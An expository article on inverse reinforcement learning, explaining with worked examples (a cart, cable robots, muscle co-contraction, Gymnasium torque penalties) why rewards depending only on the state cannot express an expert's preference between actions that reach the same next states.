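# When rewards that depend only on the state cannot express what an expert prefers

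## What a reward function can depend on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A reward function scores how well the program is doing. Designers can base the score only on the situations the program reaches, or also on the actions it takes to reach them. This choice makes no difference for many tasks, but it does for driving along a highway.

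Two cars travel the same two kilometres of flat road. One driver holds 80 km/h. The other's speed repeatedly drifts between 75 and 85 but averages 80, so both arrive after 90 seconds. Swings of that size every 18 seconds can raise fuel use by 20%, according to *Fuel-efficient driving techniques*, Natural Resources Canada's advice page for motorists. A score that depends only on where and when each car finishes is the same for both drives, even though whoever pays for the fuel would prefer the steady one.

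### States, actions and returns

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes such a problem in the standard way, as a Markov decision process. A state s is the situation at one moment, for instance the car's position and the time. An action a is what the agent does in that state. The dynamics T(s'|s,a) are the probabilities of each next state s', given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on anything that happened earlier, which is what "Markov" means. A policy π(a|s) is a way of behaving, written as the probability of each action in each state.

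The agent receives a reward at every step. The return is the sum of these rewards with later ones scaled down, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 received three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Arguments about rewards mostly run through two further quantities. The value function V(s) is the expected return of an agent who starts in s and acts optimally. The Q-value is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

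Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over the next states s'.

An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so an expert's preference for one action over another in the same state is a difference between their Q-values. By the definition of a Q-value, that difference can come only from the immediate reward or the expected value of the next state.

### Four forms of reward

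The formula above has a reward that depends on the state and the action. Researchers use four forms in all:

- r(s) depends on the current state. A driver might lose one point for every step on which the car has not yet arrived.
- r(s,s') depends on the current state and the next one, as when a driver pays for ending up in a different lane.
- r(s,a) depends on the current state and the action. The driver pays for the fuel that a given press of the pedal burns at the current speed.
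- r(s,a,s') depends on all of these. Hard braking costs a little, and a lot more if the car then skids.

A state-only reward can be based on the agent's current state or on the state it enters next, with no real difference between the two. Switching from the current state to the next removes r(s₀) from the return and divides the rest by γ, and neither change affects which policy is best.

For fixed dynamics, r(s,a,s') is no more general than r(s,a), as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out. An agent who maximises expected return loses nothing if an average replaces the reward that varies with the outcome:

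r(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) r(s,a,s'), summed over s'.

Suppose the reward for hard braking on a wet bend is −1 if the tyres hold and −50 if the car skids, and it skids one time in ten. The averaged reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−50) = −5.9. With better tyres, the car skids only one time in a hundred, and the average becomes −1.49 even though the original reward has not changed. The averaged reward is therefore equivalent to the original only as long as the dynamics stay the same.

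Averaging r(s,s') over next states also gives a reward that varies with the action, but only through the probability of each next state. Two actions with the same probabilities always get the same average, and the impossibility proof for state-only rewards builds on this. With r(s), the immediate reward in the Q-value is the same for every action available in s. The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh, show that r(s) therefore cancels when one compares those actions, leaving only the expected value of the next state.

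### Inferring a reward from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the behaviour of an expert, meaning the person or program whose choices researchers take to reveal that function. This is useful when a reward function is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but did not trust themselves to specify a reward function for driving well. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the usual data as a log of triples, each containing a state, the action the expert took and the state that followed, but no reward.

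Behaviour alone does not determine the reward. As Cao and colleagues note, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behaviour. An expert who always takes the best action shows which action is best, but not by how much.

Much of the theory therefore assumes a soft-optimal expert, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value divided by a temperature λ:

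π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), summed over all actions b available in s.

If two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9, such an expert takes the better one more than 99.99% of the time at λ = 0.1, about 73% at λ = 1, and about 52% at λ = 10. As λ approaches zero, the soft-optimal expert becomes an ordinary optimal expert.

The formula follows from giving the agent a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. The Q-values then include the expected future bonuses, and V(s) becomes λ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ) instead of the maximum Q-value. Gleave and Toyer defend the bonus as a way of treating human mistakes as random. Economists derive the same formula from dynamic discrete choice models, in which a person always picks the best option, but each option's value includes a random shock that only the person can see. Kang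 proves that when λ = 1 and the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with unit scale and mean zero, the two accounts predict exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data on choices could distinguish them.

For anyone who wants the reward, the gain is that choice frequencies now carry sizes. Rearranging the formula gives

λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b),

so an expert who splits 73 to 27 at λ = 1 has a gap of 1 between the two Q-values.

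Early IRL worked with state-only rewards. Cao and colleagues recount that Ng and Russell, in one of the first machine-learning treatments (2000), assumed a reward that depends only on the state. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng also used a state-only reward, a weighted sum of features such as whether the car is in the middle lane. The restriction looks more like a convenience than a considered view about experts. Abbeel and Ng note in a footnote that state-action rewards would add no difficulty to their method. Their list of what drivers care about includes not changing lanes too often, which a single snapshot of the road does not show. Another of their example features, whether the car has just collided with another one, fits into a state-only reward only because the state includes some record of what just happened.

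### Potential shaping

Part of the ambiguity in IRL is harmless. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, known as potential shaping, leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. They also proved that, apart from positive rescaling, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the decision process.

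The reason is that terms from consecutive steps cancel. One step adds γΦ(s'), and the next subtracts Φ(s'), which the return scales by a further γ, so the two sum to zero. As long as Φ stays bounded and is zero at the end of a task that ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains over the whole run, and the agent cannot change the starting state.

As a small check, suppose a driver at a junction can take the motorway or the back road. The motorway gives a reward of 2 immediately and 0 at the next step, while the back road gives 1 and then 3. Both lead to the town, where the task ends. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 5 at the junction, 10 on the motorway, and 0 on the back road and in the town.

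| Route | Original rewards | Original return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 2, then 0 | 2.0 | 6, then −10 | −3.0 |
| Back road | 1, then 3 | 3.7 | −4, then 3 | −1.3 |

Shaping makes the motorway look far better on the first step, with a reward of 6 against −4 for the back road. But it lowers both returns by 5, the value of Φ at the junction, so the back road's return is still 1.7 higher.

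For a soft-optimal expert with known γ and λ under known, fixed dynamics, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity in the reward. Cao and colleagues make this plausible with a count. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The expert's probabilities sum to one in each state, so they give only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one per state, which is the number needed to specify Φ. A strictly optimal expert leaves more ambiguity, because many rewards make the same action best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.

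Adding a shaping term to a reward r(s) makes the reward depend on the next state and, after averaging over next states, on the action, but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. An action-dependent term in a reward function therefore does not by itself show that a state-only reward would fail. To establish that, one has to show that no r(s) yields the expert's preference.

### Missing from the reward, the recording or the state

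Papers use the label "state-only" for different things that are easy to confuse. A state-only reward is a hypothesis that the expert cares about actions only for the states they lead to. State-only demonstrations are data that show the states an expert visited but not the actions taken, as a GPS log shows a car's route but not how the driver used the pedals.

A state-only reward and a log without actions can each occur without the other. An engineer can fit r(s) to a log that includes every pedal movement. A GPS log may come from a driver who cares a great deal about fuel, and whose preferences therefore depend on actions the log doesn't record. The two tend to occur together because r(s) is convenient when the actions are missing. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) shows that its learning algorithm still runs on trajectories containing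 only visited states, provided that the reward is state-only. Choosing r(s) for this reason is not evidence that the expert was indifferent to the actions.

Omitting a relevant fact from the state description is a separate problem, and letting the reward depend on actions may not fix it. Natural Resources Canada advises drivers to hold a steady speed except on hills, where it recommends letting the speed drop on the way up and regaining it on the way down. Suppose an observer's state includes the car's speed but not the slope of the road. A good driver will then seem to speed up and slow down for no reason. Even a state-action reward must give easing off the pedal at a given speed the same score on a climb as on the flat, because both situations are the same state in that description.

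The designer decides what goes into the state. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving Using Cognitive Driver Behavioral Models and Reinforcement Learning*, trained an energy-saving policy for a battery-electric car on a simulated highway. The more sophisticated simulated drivers around it acted on 11 observations: the distance to each of five neighbouring vehicles, how fast each distance was changing, and the lane. The electric car's state included these 11 plus its own speed and battery charge. With the original 11 alone, a car travelling at 70 km/h and one at 110 km/h could be in the same state.

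Whether a reward is "state-only" therefore depends on what the state includes. In the earlier example of two kilometres of flat road, suppose the state is the car's position and the time, recorded every 18 seconds. If each swing in speed takes 18 seconds, both cars cover 400 metres between records, so they pass through identical states and no r(s) can distinguish them. If the state also includes speed, recorded every second, the unsteady driver passes through states at 75 and 85 km/h that the steady driver never visits. A reward that favours 80 km/h can then distinguish the drives, though it uses speed only as a proxy for fuel use. If the state includes the fuel gauge reading, r(s) can penalise fuel use directly.

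Reward formulas in driving research can also be either state-only or state-action, depending on how the designer defines the state. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) rewards distance travelled per unit of fuel, with a fuel rate that depends on speed and acceleration, and *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) computes the power at an electric car's wheels from the same two quantities. If acceleration is the action the agent chooses, a reward based on these quantities is a state-action reward. The same formula becomes a state-only reward if the designer includes the car's current acceleration in the state, which is a form of state augmentation.

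## Why a state-only reward cannot separate two actions with the same next state

Once the designer has fixed what the state includes, a short calculation shows which preferences a state-only reward can produce. Take two actions, a and b, that an agent can choose between in the same state s. Subtracting one Q-value from the other gives

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = [r(s,a) − r(s,b)] + γ Σ (T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)) V(s'), summed over the next states s'.

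With a state-only reward, r(s) cancels and the square bracket is zero. If the two actions also lead to each next state with the same probability, every T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b) is zero, and so is the sum, whatever the values V(s') are. The two Q-values are therefore equal. An ordinary optimal agent has no reason to choose either action over the other, and a soft-optimal agent chooses them equally often at every temperature. If an expert prefers one action, no r(s) can reproduce that preference.

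Batra (2026) states in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* that a policy is optimal under r(s) exactly when, in every state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high after the policy's action as after any other action. For two actions with the same next-state probabilities, this condition reduces to 0 ≥ 0 under every r(s), so the two actions always tie. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell aimed to characterise every reward under which a given policy is optimal, and their derivation, which Oh reproduces, already ends in a non-strict inequality.

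*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers the extreme case where the agent's actions never affect the probabilities of the next state. Every policy then has the same value under a state-only reward.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

Rewards of the forms r(s') and r(s,s') also cannot separate two actions that have the same next-state probabilities, because the expected reward is the same for both. Potential shaping adds a term that depends only on s and s', so no choice of Φ can separate them either.

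A state-only reward still cannot separate a from b if it changes over time or scores the whole sequence of states, because both actions leave the agent with the same options and the same chances of every future sequence. The proof does not apply to a reward r(s,a,s'), which can give the same next state a different score depending on the action that led there.

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that averaging a reward over next states is also valid when an agent must keep certain total costs within limits. A limit on total fuel could make an expert drive gently even if the reward depended only on the state. But the preference for gentle driving would then come from the limit, which depends on the actions, not from the reward.

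### A cart with two ways to reach the goal

A cart stands at a start S and has to reach a goal G, where the task ends. The expert can accelerate gently, at a cost of 1, or hard, at a cost of 4. Either way the cart is certain to be at G after one step. The Q-values are

Q(S, gentle) = −1 + γV(G) and Q(S, hard) = −4 + γV(G).

Reaching the goal is worth the same after either action, so the two actions' values differ by 3. At λ = 1, a soft-optimal expert chooses the gentle action with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%.

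Any state-only reward predicts that the expert will choose each action 50% of the time. Adding 1,000 to the reward at G or subtracting 1,000 from the reward at S changes both actions' Q-values by the same amount. Even with a million recorded choices, 95% of them gentle, the best-fitting state-only reward still predicts an even split.

Some learning algorithms exploit ties between such actions. In *Estimating Q(s,s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients*, Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2020) assume that the reward doesn't depend on the action. Their program learns one value for each move from a state to a neighbouring state, and a separate model then finds an action that makes the move. They tested this on an 11 × 11 grid, with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reached the goal, and gave the agent several copies of each of the four moves. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns a separate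 value for every action, got worse as the number of copies grew, while the new method was unaffected.

Unlike the copies in that grid, the cart's two accelerations are not interchangeable. The method would learn a single value for the move from S to G, and the model that finds the action could return either acceleration.

One algorithm in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) goes further by storing a copy of each experience, including the reward, under every action that it estimates would have led to the same next state. If the cart accelerates gently and receives a reward of −1, the algorithm also records a hard acceleration with a reward of −1. The paper's formal set-up allows the reward to depend on the action, but copying the reward is only safe if actions that lead to the same next state also have the same reward.

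### When the next states are only similar

Two real actions rarely have exactly the same effect, so it matters how quickly the result weakens as the effects diverge. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)| over all next states. It is 0 if the two actions have identical next-state probabilities and 1 if they never lead to the same state. For a state-only reward,

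|Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)| ≤ γ × total variation distance × (highest V − lowest V).

The total variation distance is the amount of probability that switching from b to a moves from some next states to others. Moving one unit of probability changes the expected value by at most the gap between the values of the best and worst states. A state-only reward can therefore express a strong preference between two actions with nearly identical next-state distributions only if it makes the values of some states very far apart.

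Suppose the gentle acceleration sometimes fails. It gets the cart to G with probability 0.98 and otherwise leaves it at S, while the hard one still always arrives. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. With a state-only reward,

Q(S, gentle) − Q(S, hard) = 0.9 × 0.02 × (V(S) − V(G)) = 0.018 × (V(S) − V(G)).

If the expert still chooses gentle 95% of the time, the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are 3, so V(S) must exceed V(G) by 3/0.018, or about 167. If V(G) is 0, the reward must be about 164 for every step the cart spends at the start.

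The fitted reward matches the expert's choice frequencies exactly but reverses the purpose of the task. It assigns a higher reward to being at the start than to being at the goal, so gentle acceleration is better than hard acceleration because gentle acceleration sometimes fails. The engineer couldn't detect this error from the recorded choices, since the reward predicts them correctly.

The mistake becomes obvious once the agent has a third option, waiting, which leaves the cart at S for certain. Under the fitted reward, waiting earns 164 per step indefinitely, so V(S) rises to about 1,636. The log-odds in favour of waiting over gentle acceleration are then more than 1,400, so in practice the cart never leaves S.

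Suppose the engineer now collects new data from an expert who can also wait. The expert wants to get to the goal, and chooses gentle 94.7% of the time, hard 4.7% and wait 0.6%. This time no state-only reward fits. Gentle acceleration has the same effect as hard acceleration 98% of the time and the same effect as waiting 2% of the time, so under any r(s)

Q(S, gentle) = 0.98 × Q(S, hard) + 0.02 × Q(S, wait).

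An average can't be higher than both of the numbers it averages. If the goal is worth more than the start, hard is best and wait is worst. If the start is worth more, the order is reversed. Gentle is always in between, unless all three tie.

An action whose next-state probabilities are a mixture of those of other actions can never be strictly the best under a state-only reward. A cautious or economical action will often be such a mixture if it usually has the same effect as a more forceful one and otherwise has no effect.

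### The exact condition for a soft-optimal expert

Cao and colleagues give a condition that covers all of these cases. Their Theorem 1 starts from any policy that gives every action some probability. For each function v that assigns a number to every state, there is exactly one reward that makes the policy soft-optimal and has v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s'), summed over s'.

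For any such policy, therefore, each function v gives a different state-action reward that explains the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the equivalent result in economics to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models.

A state-only reward explains the policy if, for some v, this formula gives the same number for every action in a state. Setting r(s,a) equal to r(s,b) removes v(s) and leaves

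λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = γ Σ (T(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,b)) v(s'), for every state s and every pair of actions a and b.

This condition is equivalent to Theorem 5, where Cao and colleagues compare every action with one fixed reference action. A reward that doesn't depend on the action exists if and only if some v satisfies all the equations. Putting that v into the formula from Theorem 1 gives such a reward.

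The left side is the expert's preference and the right side is what a state-only reward can supply. In the cart examples only the difference d = v(S) − v(G) matters:

| Version of the cart | What the condition requires | State-only reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Both accelerations always arrive | 3 = 0 | None |
| Gentle arrives 98% of the time | 3 = 0.018d | One with d ≈ 167 |
| Gentle arrives 98% of the time, and the expert can wait | 3 = 0.018d and −2 = 0.9d | None |

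The first equation in the last row compares gentle with hard, and the second compares wait with hard.

Whether a solution exists doesn't depend on λ or γ, as long as both are positive, because changing either one only rescales v. An observer can therefore run the test without knowing how noisy or how patient the expert is. The test requires only the choice probabilities and the dynamics. Cao and colleagues show that a long enough record of a soft-optimal expert yields both, provided that every state can be reached from every other. The observer counts how often the expert takes each action in each state, and how often each next state follows.

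### How many policies pass the test

Cao and colleagues describe the condition as a system of |A| × |S| equations in |S| unknowns, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, and call the existence of a solution "a non-trivial assumption". Both counts are somewhat high. |S| of the equations compare the reference action with itself and reduce to 0 = 0, which leaves |S|(|A| − 1). Adding a constant to v doesn't change the equations, because the probabilities of the next states sum to one after either action, so at most |S| − 1 of the unknowns have any effect.

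When every state offers at least two actions, the equations outnumber the effective unknowns. With 100 states and four actions in each, 300 equations constrain at most 99 unknowns. A state-only reward has zero probability of exactly explaining choice probabilities drawn at random from a continuous distribution. The second version of the cart could pass only because it had one equation and one effective unknown. The goal, where the task ends, offers no choice, so it adds no equation.

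An example from Batra shows what the surplus equations rule out. There are two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. From state 0, action a leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action b with probability 0.6. From state 1, action a stays there with probability 0.3 and action b with probability 0.5. All four sets of next-state probabilities are different, so the two actions have different effects in both states.

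Choosing b instead of a raises the probability that state 1 comes next by 0.4 in state 0 and by 0.2 in state 1. Under the condition, the expert's log-odds for b over a must therefore be twice as large in state 0 as in state 1. An expert who chooses b 88% of the time in state 0 (log-odds of 2) must choose it 73% of the time in state 1. If the expert actually chooses b 80% of the time in state 1, no state-only reward can explain the expert's choices.

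Batra works out every case for an expert who always takes the best action. If state 1 has the higher reward, b is the only optimal action in both states. If state 0 has the higher reward, a is the only optimal action in both. If the rewards are equal, both actions are optimal in both states. A state-only reward can therefore make only two of the four possible fixed policies uniquely optimal. It can't single out the policy of taking b in state 0 and a in state 1, though an expert might well follow that policy if b carried a large penalty in state 1.

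If an expert's reward is state-only, all the equations hold, however many there are. A policy that satisfies hundreds of surplus equations is therefore strong evidence for a state-only reward, because this would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Failure is harder to interpret, because it can result from action costs, an expert who isn't soft-optimal, or a state description that leaves out something the expert can see. Frequencies from a finite record will also differ slightly from exact equality, so an observer has to check whether the mismatch is larger than sampling error would produce.

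Where no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v that minimises the squared errors in the equations. By that measure, the resulting reward depends on the action as little as possible. For the cart with the option to wait, with hard as the reference action, this gives d ≈ −2.2, so the goal is again worth more than the start. The reward from Theorem 1 still depends on the action and reproduces the expert. But a state-only reward with the same d predicts gentle 46% of the time, hard 47% and wait 7%. It captures the expert's dislike of waiting reasonably well but entirely loses the preference for gentle over hard.

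### Matching the expert by breaking ties

One could argue that, despite the proof, a state-only reward is enough for an expert who always accelerates gently. In the original cart example, where the cart always arrives under either acceleration, the two actions tie under any r(s), so always choosing gentle is an optimal policy. A programmer who breaks ties in favour of gentle can reproduce the expert exactly.

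A constant reward also passes this test, whatever the expert does. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem with a stricter definition. It defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, and a reward captures the task only if every acceptable policy has a strictly higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. If gentle acceleration is the only acceptable policy for the cart, no state-only reward meets this standard.

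A reward that depends on both state and action can separate two actions with the same next state. Batra proves that if a policy is optimal under some reward, adding any small bonus ε to the action it takes in each state makes it the only optimal policy. For example, if gentle acceleration is already optimal, a bonus of 0.01 is enough to make it the only optimal choice. Every policy is optimal under a reward of zero, so any policy that takes one fixed action in each state is the only optimal policy under some r(s,a).

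Abel and colleagues show that state-action rewards also cannot express some more complicated tasks. One is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable and the state is only the agent's position. No reward that depends on the state, action and next state makes those four policies better than all the others. The cart's task is much simpler, and the reward fails to express it only because the reward leaves out the action.

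They also give a polynomial-time procedure for deciding whether a suitable reward exists. It computes how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted, and looks for the reward that separates the acceptable policies from the others by the widest margin. The gentle and hard policies visit the same states at the same times, so if the reward can depend only on the state, the widest margin is zero and the procedure finds that no suitable reward exists.

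We could add an explicit rule to r(s) that when two actions tie, the agent takes the one that uses less energy. This works for the original cart, but the rule is itself an action penalty, applied only to ties. It suits an expert who would never give up any progress towards the goal to save energy.

A tie-breaking rule works only when the two actions have exactly equal Q-values. If gentle acceleration fails 2% of the time and the goal is worth more than the start, hard acceleration has the higher Q-value under a state-only reward, so the rule never applies. An expert may still accept a 2% chance of delay to avoid 3 extra units of effort. To represent that trade-off, the reward needs to include how much effort each action takes.

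## Energy, effort and direct costs

The cart is idealised, but some real machines can also make exactly the same movement with more or less effort, because they have more motors than directions to move in.

### Cables that pull against each other

A cable-driven parallel robot holds a platform in the air with several cables, each wound on a motorised winch. Cables can pull but not push, so engineers often fit more of them than the platform has directions of motion. Many combinations of tension can then hold the platform in the same place. For example, if four cables move a platform within a vertical plane, their tensions only have to balance the horizontal and vertical forces. This gives two equations in four unknowns, which leaves a two-dimensional range of solutions.

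A platform sits still on a horizontal rail, with a cable running to a winch at each end. *Generalizing deep reinforcement learning across cable-driven parallel robot configurations with actuator-level policies* (Bouaouda, Boutayeb and colleagues, 2026) lists a motor with a torque constant of 0.123 newton-metres per ampere and a drum radius of 0.0178 metres, so each ampere adds about 6.9 newtons of tension. If the controller sends 1 ampere to each motor, each cable pulls with 6.9 newtons. If it sends 6 amperes to each, each cable pulls with 41.5 newtons. The pulls cancel in both cases, so the platform stays still. The heat lost in the motor windings grows with the square of the current, so the second action wastes 36 times as much energy. If the state is the platform's position and speed, no reward r(s) can express a preference for the 1-ampere action.

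Bouaouda and colleagues trained their controller with three penalties:

r = −1 × position error − 0.001 × (motor current)² − 0.5 × excess command.

The excess command is the gap between the motor speed the controller commands and the nearest speed that keeps the current within safe limits. The researchers chose the three weights after extensive testing. They explain that position error alone was not enough because several solutions reach the same position, and the controller may oscillate between them, which makes the control signal noisy. One would expect this oscillation, since those solutions have the same position error.

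In the two-cable example, the current penalty is 0.002 per step at 1 ampere and 0.072 at 6 amperes. If the formula takes metres and amperes, the difference is worth a position error of 7 centimetres. (The paper rescales its observations to between −1 and 1, so the real exchange rate may differ.)

But their state also includes the motor current, so the two actions lead to different states, one with 1 ampere in each motor and one with 6. A penalty on squared current is therefore a state-only reward. Energy use becomes an action cost for an observer who films the platform and records only its position and speed, because those records leave out the current.

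The penalty on excess commands is an action cost even when the state includes the current. Suppose a motor is turning at 10 revolutions per second and the current limit is 6.8 amperes. The robot's control loop supplies 1 ampere for each revolution per second by which the command exceeds the actual speed, so raising the command above 16.8 has no further effect. The penalty, measured in revolutions per second, is 0.6 for a command of 18 and 4.1 for a command of 25. No r(s) can reproduce that difference, because both commands produce the same current and the same motion.

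The two commands use the same energy, so this preference concerns the controller's output rather than anything physical. But Bouaouda and colleagues found the signal too noisy for a real robot without this penalty. Giving the penalty too much weight made the platform follow its path slightly less well.

### The same temperature, the same speed

Suppose a house has a heat pump and an electric heater, and a room needs 2 kilowatt-hours of heat over the next hour to stay at 20 °C. The heat pump delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity, so it would use 0.67 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while the heater would use 2. If the state consists of the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time, both choices lead to the same next state. A resident who pays the bill prefers the heat pump, but a state-only reward gives both choices the same value.

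An electric car can slow down using its friction brakes, which turn its motion into heat, or by running its motor as a generator, which returns part of the energy to the battery. A 1,500-kilogram car that slows from 80 to 50 km/h loses about 226 kilojoules of kinetic energy. If the driver follows the same speed profile with either method, the car ends up in the same place at the same speed, and only the battery charge differs. Li and colleagues included the charge in the state of their simulated electric car, so a state-only reward could penalise the loss there, which would be impossible if the state contained only position and speed.

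### Tensing opposing muscles

Bodies have redundant actuators too. As *Independent control of cocontraction and reciprocal activity during goal-directed reaching* explains, each joint in the arm has at least one pair of muscles that pull in opposite directions, and the net torque at the joint is the difference between the torques they produce. A person can therefore tense both muscles harder without changing the net torque, which physiologists call co-contraction. If holding a cup takes 5 newton-metres at the elbow, the forearm stays still whether the muscle that bends the arm supplies 5 while its opponent rests or supplies 15 while its opponent pulls back with 10.

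The tense arm presumably uses more energy. *Skeletal Muscle Measurements in Pediatric Hematology and Oncology*, a clinical review, states that co-contraction in movements such as walking lowers efficiency and increases energy use. But people who tense more while walking may also walk differently, so this does not establish how much energy tensing adds when the movement is the same. A direct test would compare one person's oxygen use while holding the same position against the same load, first relaxed and then tense.

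Also, the two actions lead to the same next state only if nothing disturbs the arm. Co-contraction stiffens the arm, so it moves less when something knocks it. If knocks are possible, tensing therefore slightly changes the probabilities of the next state. *Key Insights into Hand Biomechanics* makes the same point about the hand, where co-contraction can change the stiffness of a grip separately from its force.

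Suppose the cup holds water, and something knocks the arm in 2% of steps. A relaxed arm spills the water in half of those cases and a tense arm in a tenth of them, so the chance of a spill per step is 1% or 0.2%. The total variation distance between the two actions is 0.008. If the person keeps the arm relaxed 73% of the time, then at λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 a state-only reward has to satisfy

1 = 0.9 × 0.008 × (V(spilled) − V(held)).

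To fit the person's behaviour, a state-only reward must make the spilled state worth about 139 more than the held one, which makes a spill desirable.

An effort cost gives a more sensible account. If a spill lowers the value by 50, tensing is worth 0.36 because it prevents some spills, and an effort cost of 1.36 explains the 73%. If the cup holds hot coffee and a spill lowers the value by 500, preventing spills is worth 3.6, and with the same effort cost the person tenses the arm 90% of the time.

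Studies cited in *Independent control of cocontraction and reciprocal activity during goal-directed reaching* found that people co-contracted more when they aimed at a smaller target, faced unpredictable forces or caught a falling object. If co-contraction had no drawback, they would have little reason to do less of it at other times. Energy use may not be the only drawback. *Antagonistic muscular co-contraction for skilled, healthy piano technique*, a review of research on muscle use, acknowledges that co-contraction can sometimes limit the torque available for movement.

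Tensing opposing muscles together, or co-contraction, can also save effort. *Antagonistic co-contraction can minimize muscular effort in systems with uncertainty* argues that it can lower total effort when the outcome of a movement is uncertain. The piano review describes a study of locusts in which the muscle that extends the leg would have needed 16 times as much torque to lift a load without co-contraction. Tensing can therefore take more effort now but save effort later, and its Q-value includes both effects. A state-action reward can represent both, but an observer who wants to estimate the immediate effort has to account for the later savings.

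### Torque penalties in simulated robots

Action costs are also standard in the simulated robots on which researchers test learning algorithms. Many of these come from Gymnasium, a software library that the Farama Foundation maintains. The action is a set of joint torques, each between −1 and 1. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documents a two-legged runner with six motors, and Farama Foundation's *Ant* a four-legged robot with eight. In the current version, v5, their default rewards per step are:

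| Robot | Reward | Largest possible torque penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | forward speed − 0.1 × sum of squared torques | 0.6 |
| Ant | 1 while upright + forward speed − 0.5 × sum of squared torques − 0.0005 × sum of squared contact forces | 4 |

Running every motor at full torque therefore lowers HalfCheetah's reward by the same amount that 0.6 metres per second of speed would add, and Ant's by the amount that 4 metres per second would add. Neither robot's observations include the torques, but Ant's include the contact forces between its body and the outside world, so a state-only reward can reproduce the contact penalty.

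Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves its fingertip to a target. Amad and van der Schaar (2026), in *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport*, write its reward as

r = −(distance from fingertip to target after the step) − w × (sum of squared torques).

One study trained agents at weights w from 1 to 5 to get arms that balance accuracy and force differently. The default weight is less clear. Farama Foundation's *Reacher* gives 0.1 for v5 but adds that the defaults are effectively the same as in v4. In older Farama documentation, the reward subtracts the unweighted sum of squared torques, which is a weight of 1. It is therefore safer to check the weight in the code when comparing results on Reacher.

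None of these weights is a measured price of energy. In Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the maintainers advise setting the weight to 0 for prototyping and then raising it to suit the robot. Their sample code for a different four-legged robot uses 0.001. Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* reports speed and torque cost as two separate rewards, which users can combine with their own weights.

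The proof about identical next states covers the cable tensions but not HalfCheetah's torque penalty. HalfCheetah has one motor for each joint it can drive, so different torques produce different accelerations and therefore different velocities at the next step. Showing whether a reward that depends only on the state can express this penalty requires another test.

### Swapping destinations

Suppose the dynamics involve no chance, and an agent in state x or in state y can move to either z or w. Under a state-only reward, the Q-value of moving to z exceeds that of moving to w by γ(V(z) − V(w)), wherever the agent starts. An expert's preference between the two destinations must therefore be equally strong from x and from y. If each move has an action cost c, this is possible only when

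c(x→z) + c(y→w) = c(x→w) + c(y→z).

Suppose a frictionless joint can turn at speed 0 or 1, and a torque of 1 or −1 switches it from one speed to the other. Keeping either speed needs no torque, so the two transitions that keep the speed cost 0 in total. With HalfCheetah's control-cost weight, each switch costs 0.1, so the two switches cost 0.2 in total. No state-only reward can match these costs, because it would give both pairs of transitions the same total: each pair starts once from each speed and ends once at each speed.

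The same holds for a squared-torque penalty in a much larger class of systems. Let the next state be s' = As + Ba, with a single torque a. A state-only reward could replace the penalty only if a² = g(s') + h(s) for some functions g and h. Assume g is smooth and call its matrix of second derivatives H. Differentiating twice with respect to a gives BᵀHB = 2. Differentiating once with respect to a and once with respect to s gives BᵀHA = 0. If A is invertible, then BᵀH = 0, so BᵀHB = 0, which contradicts the first equation. HalfCheetah's dynamics are nonlinear, so this proof does not cover it, but there is no reason to expect the nonlinear terms to let a state-only reward replace the penalty.

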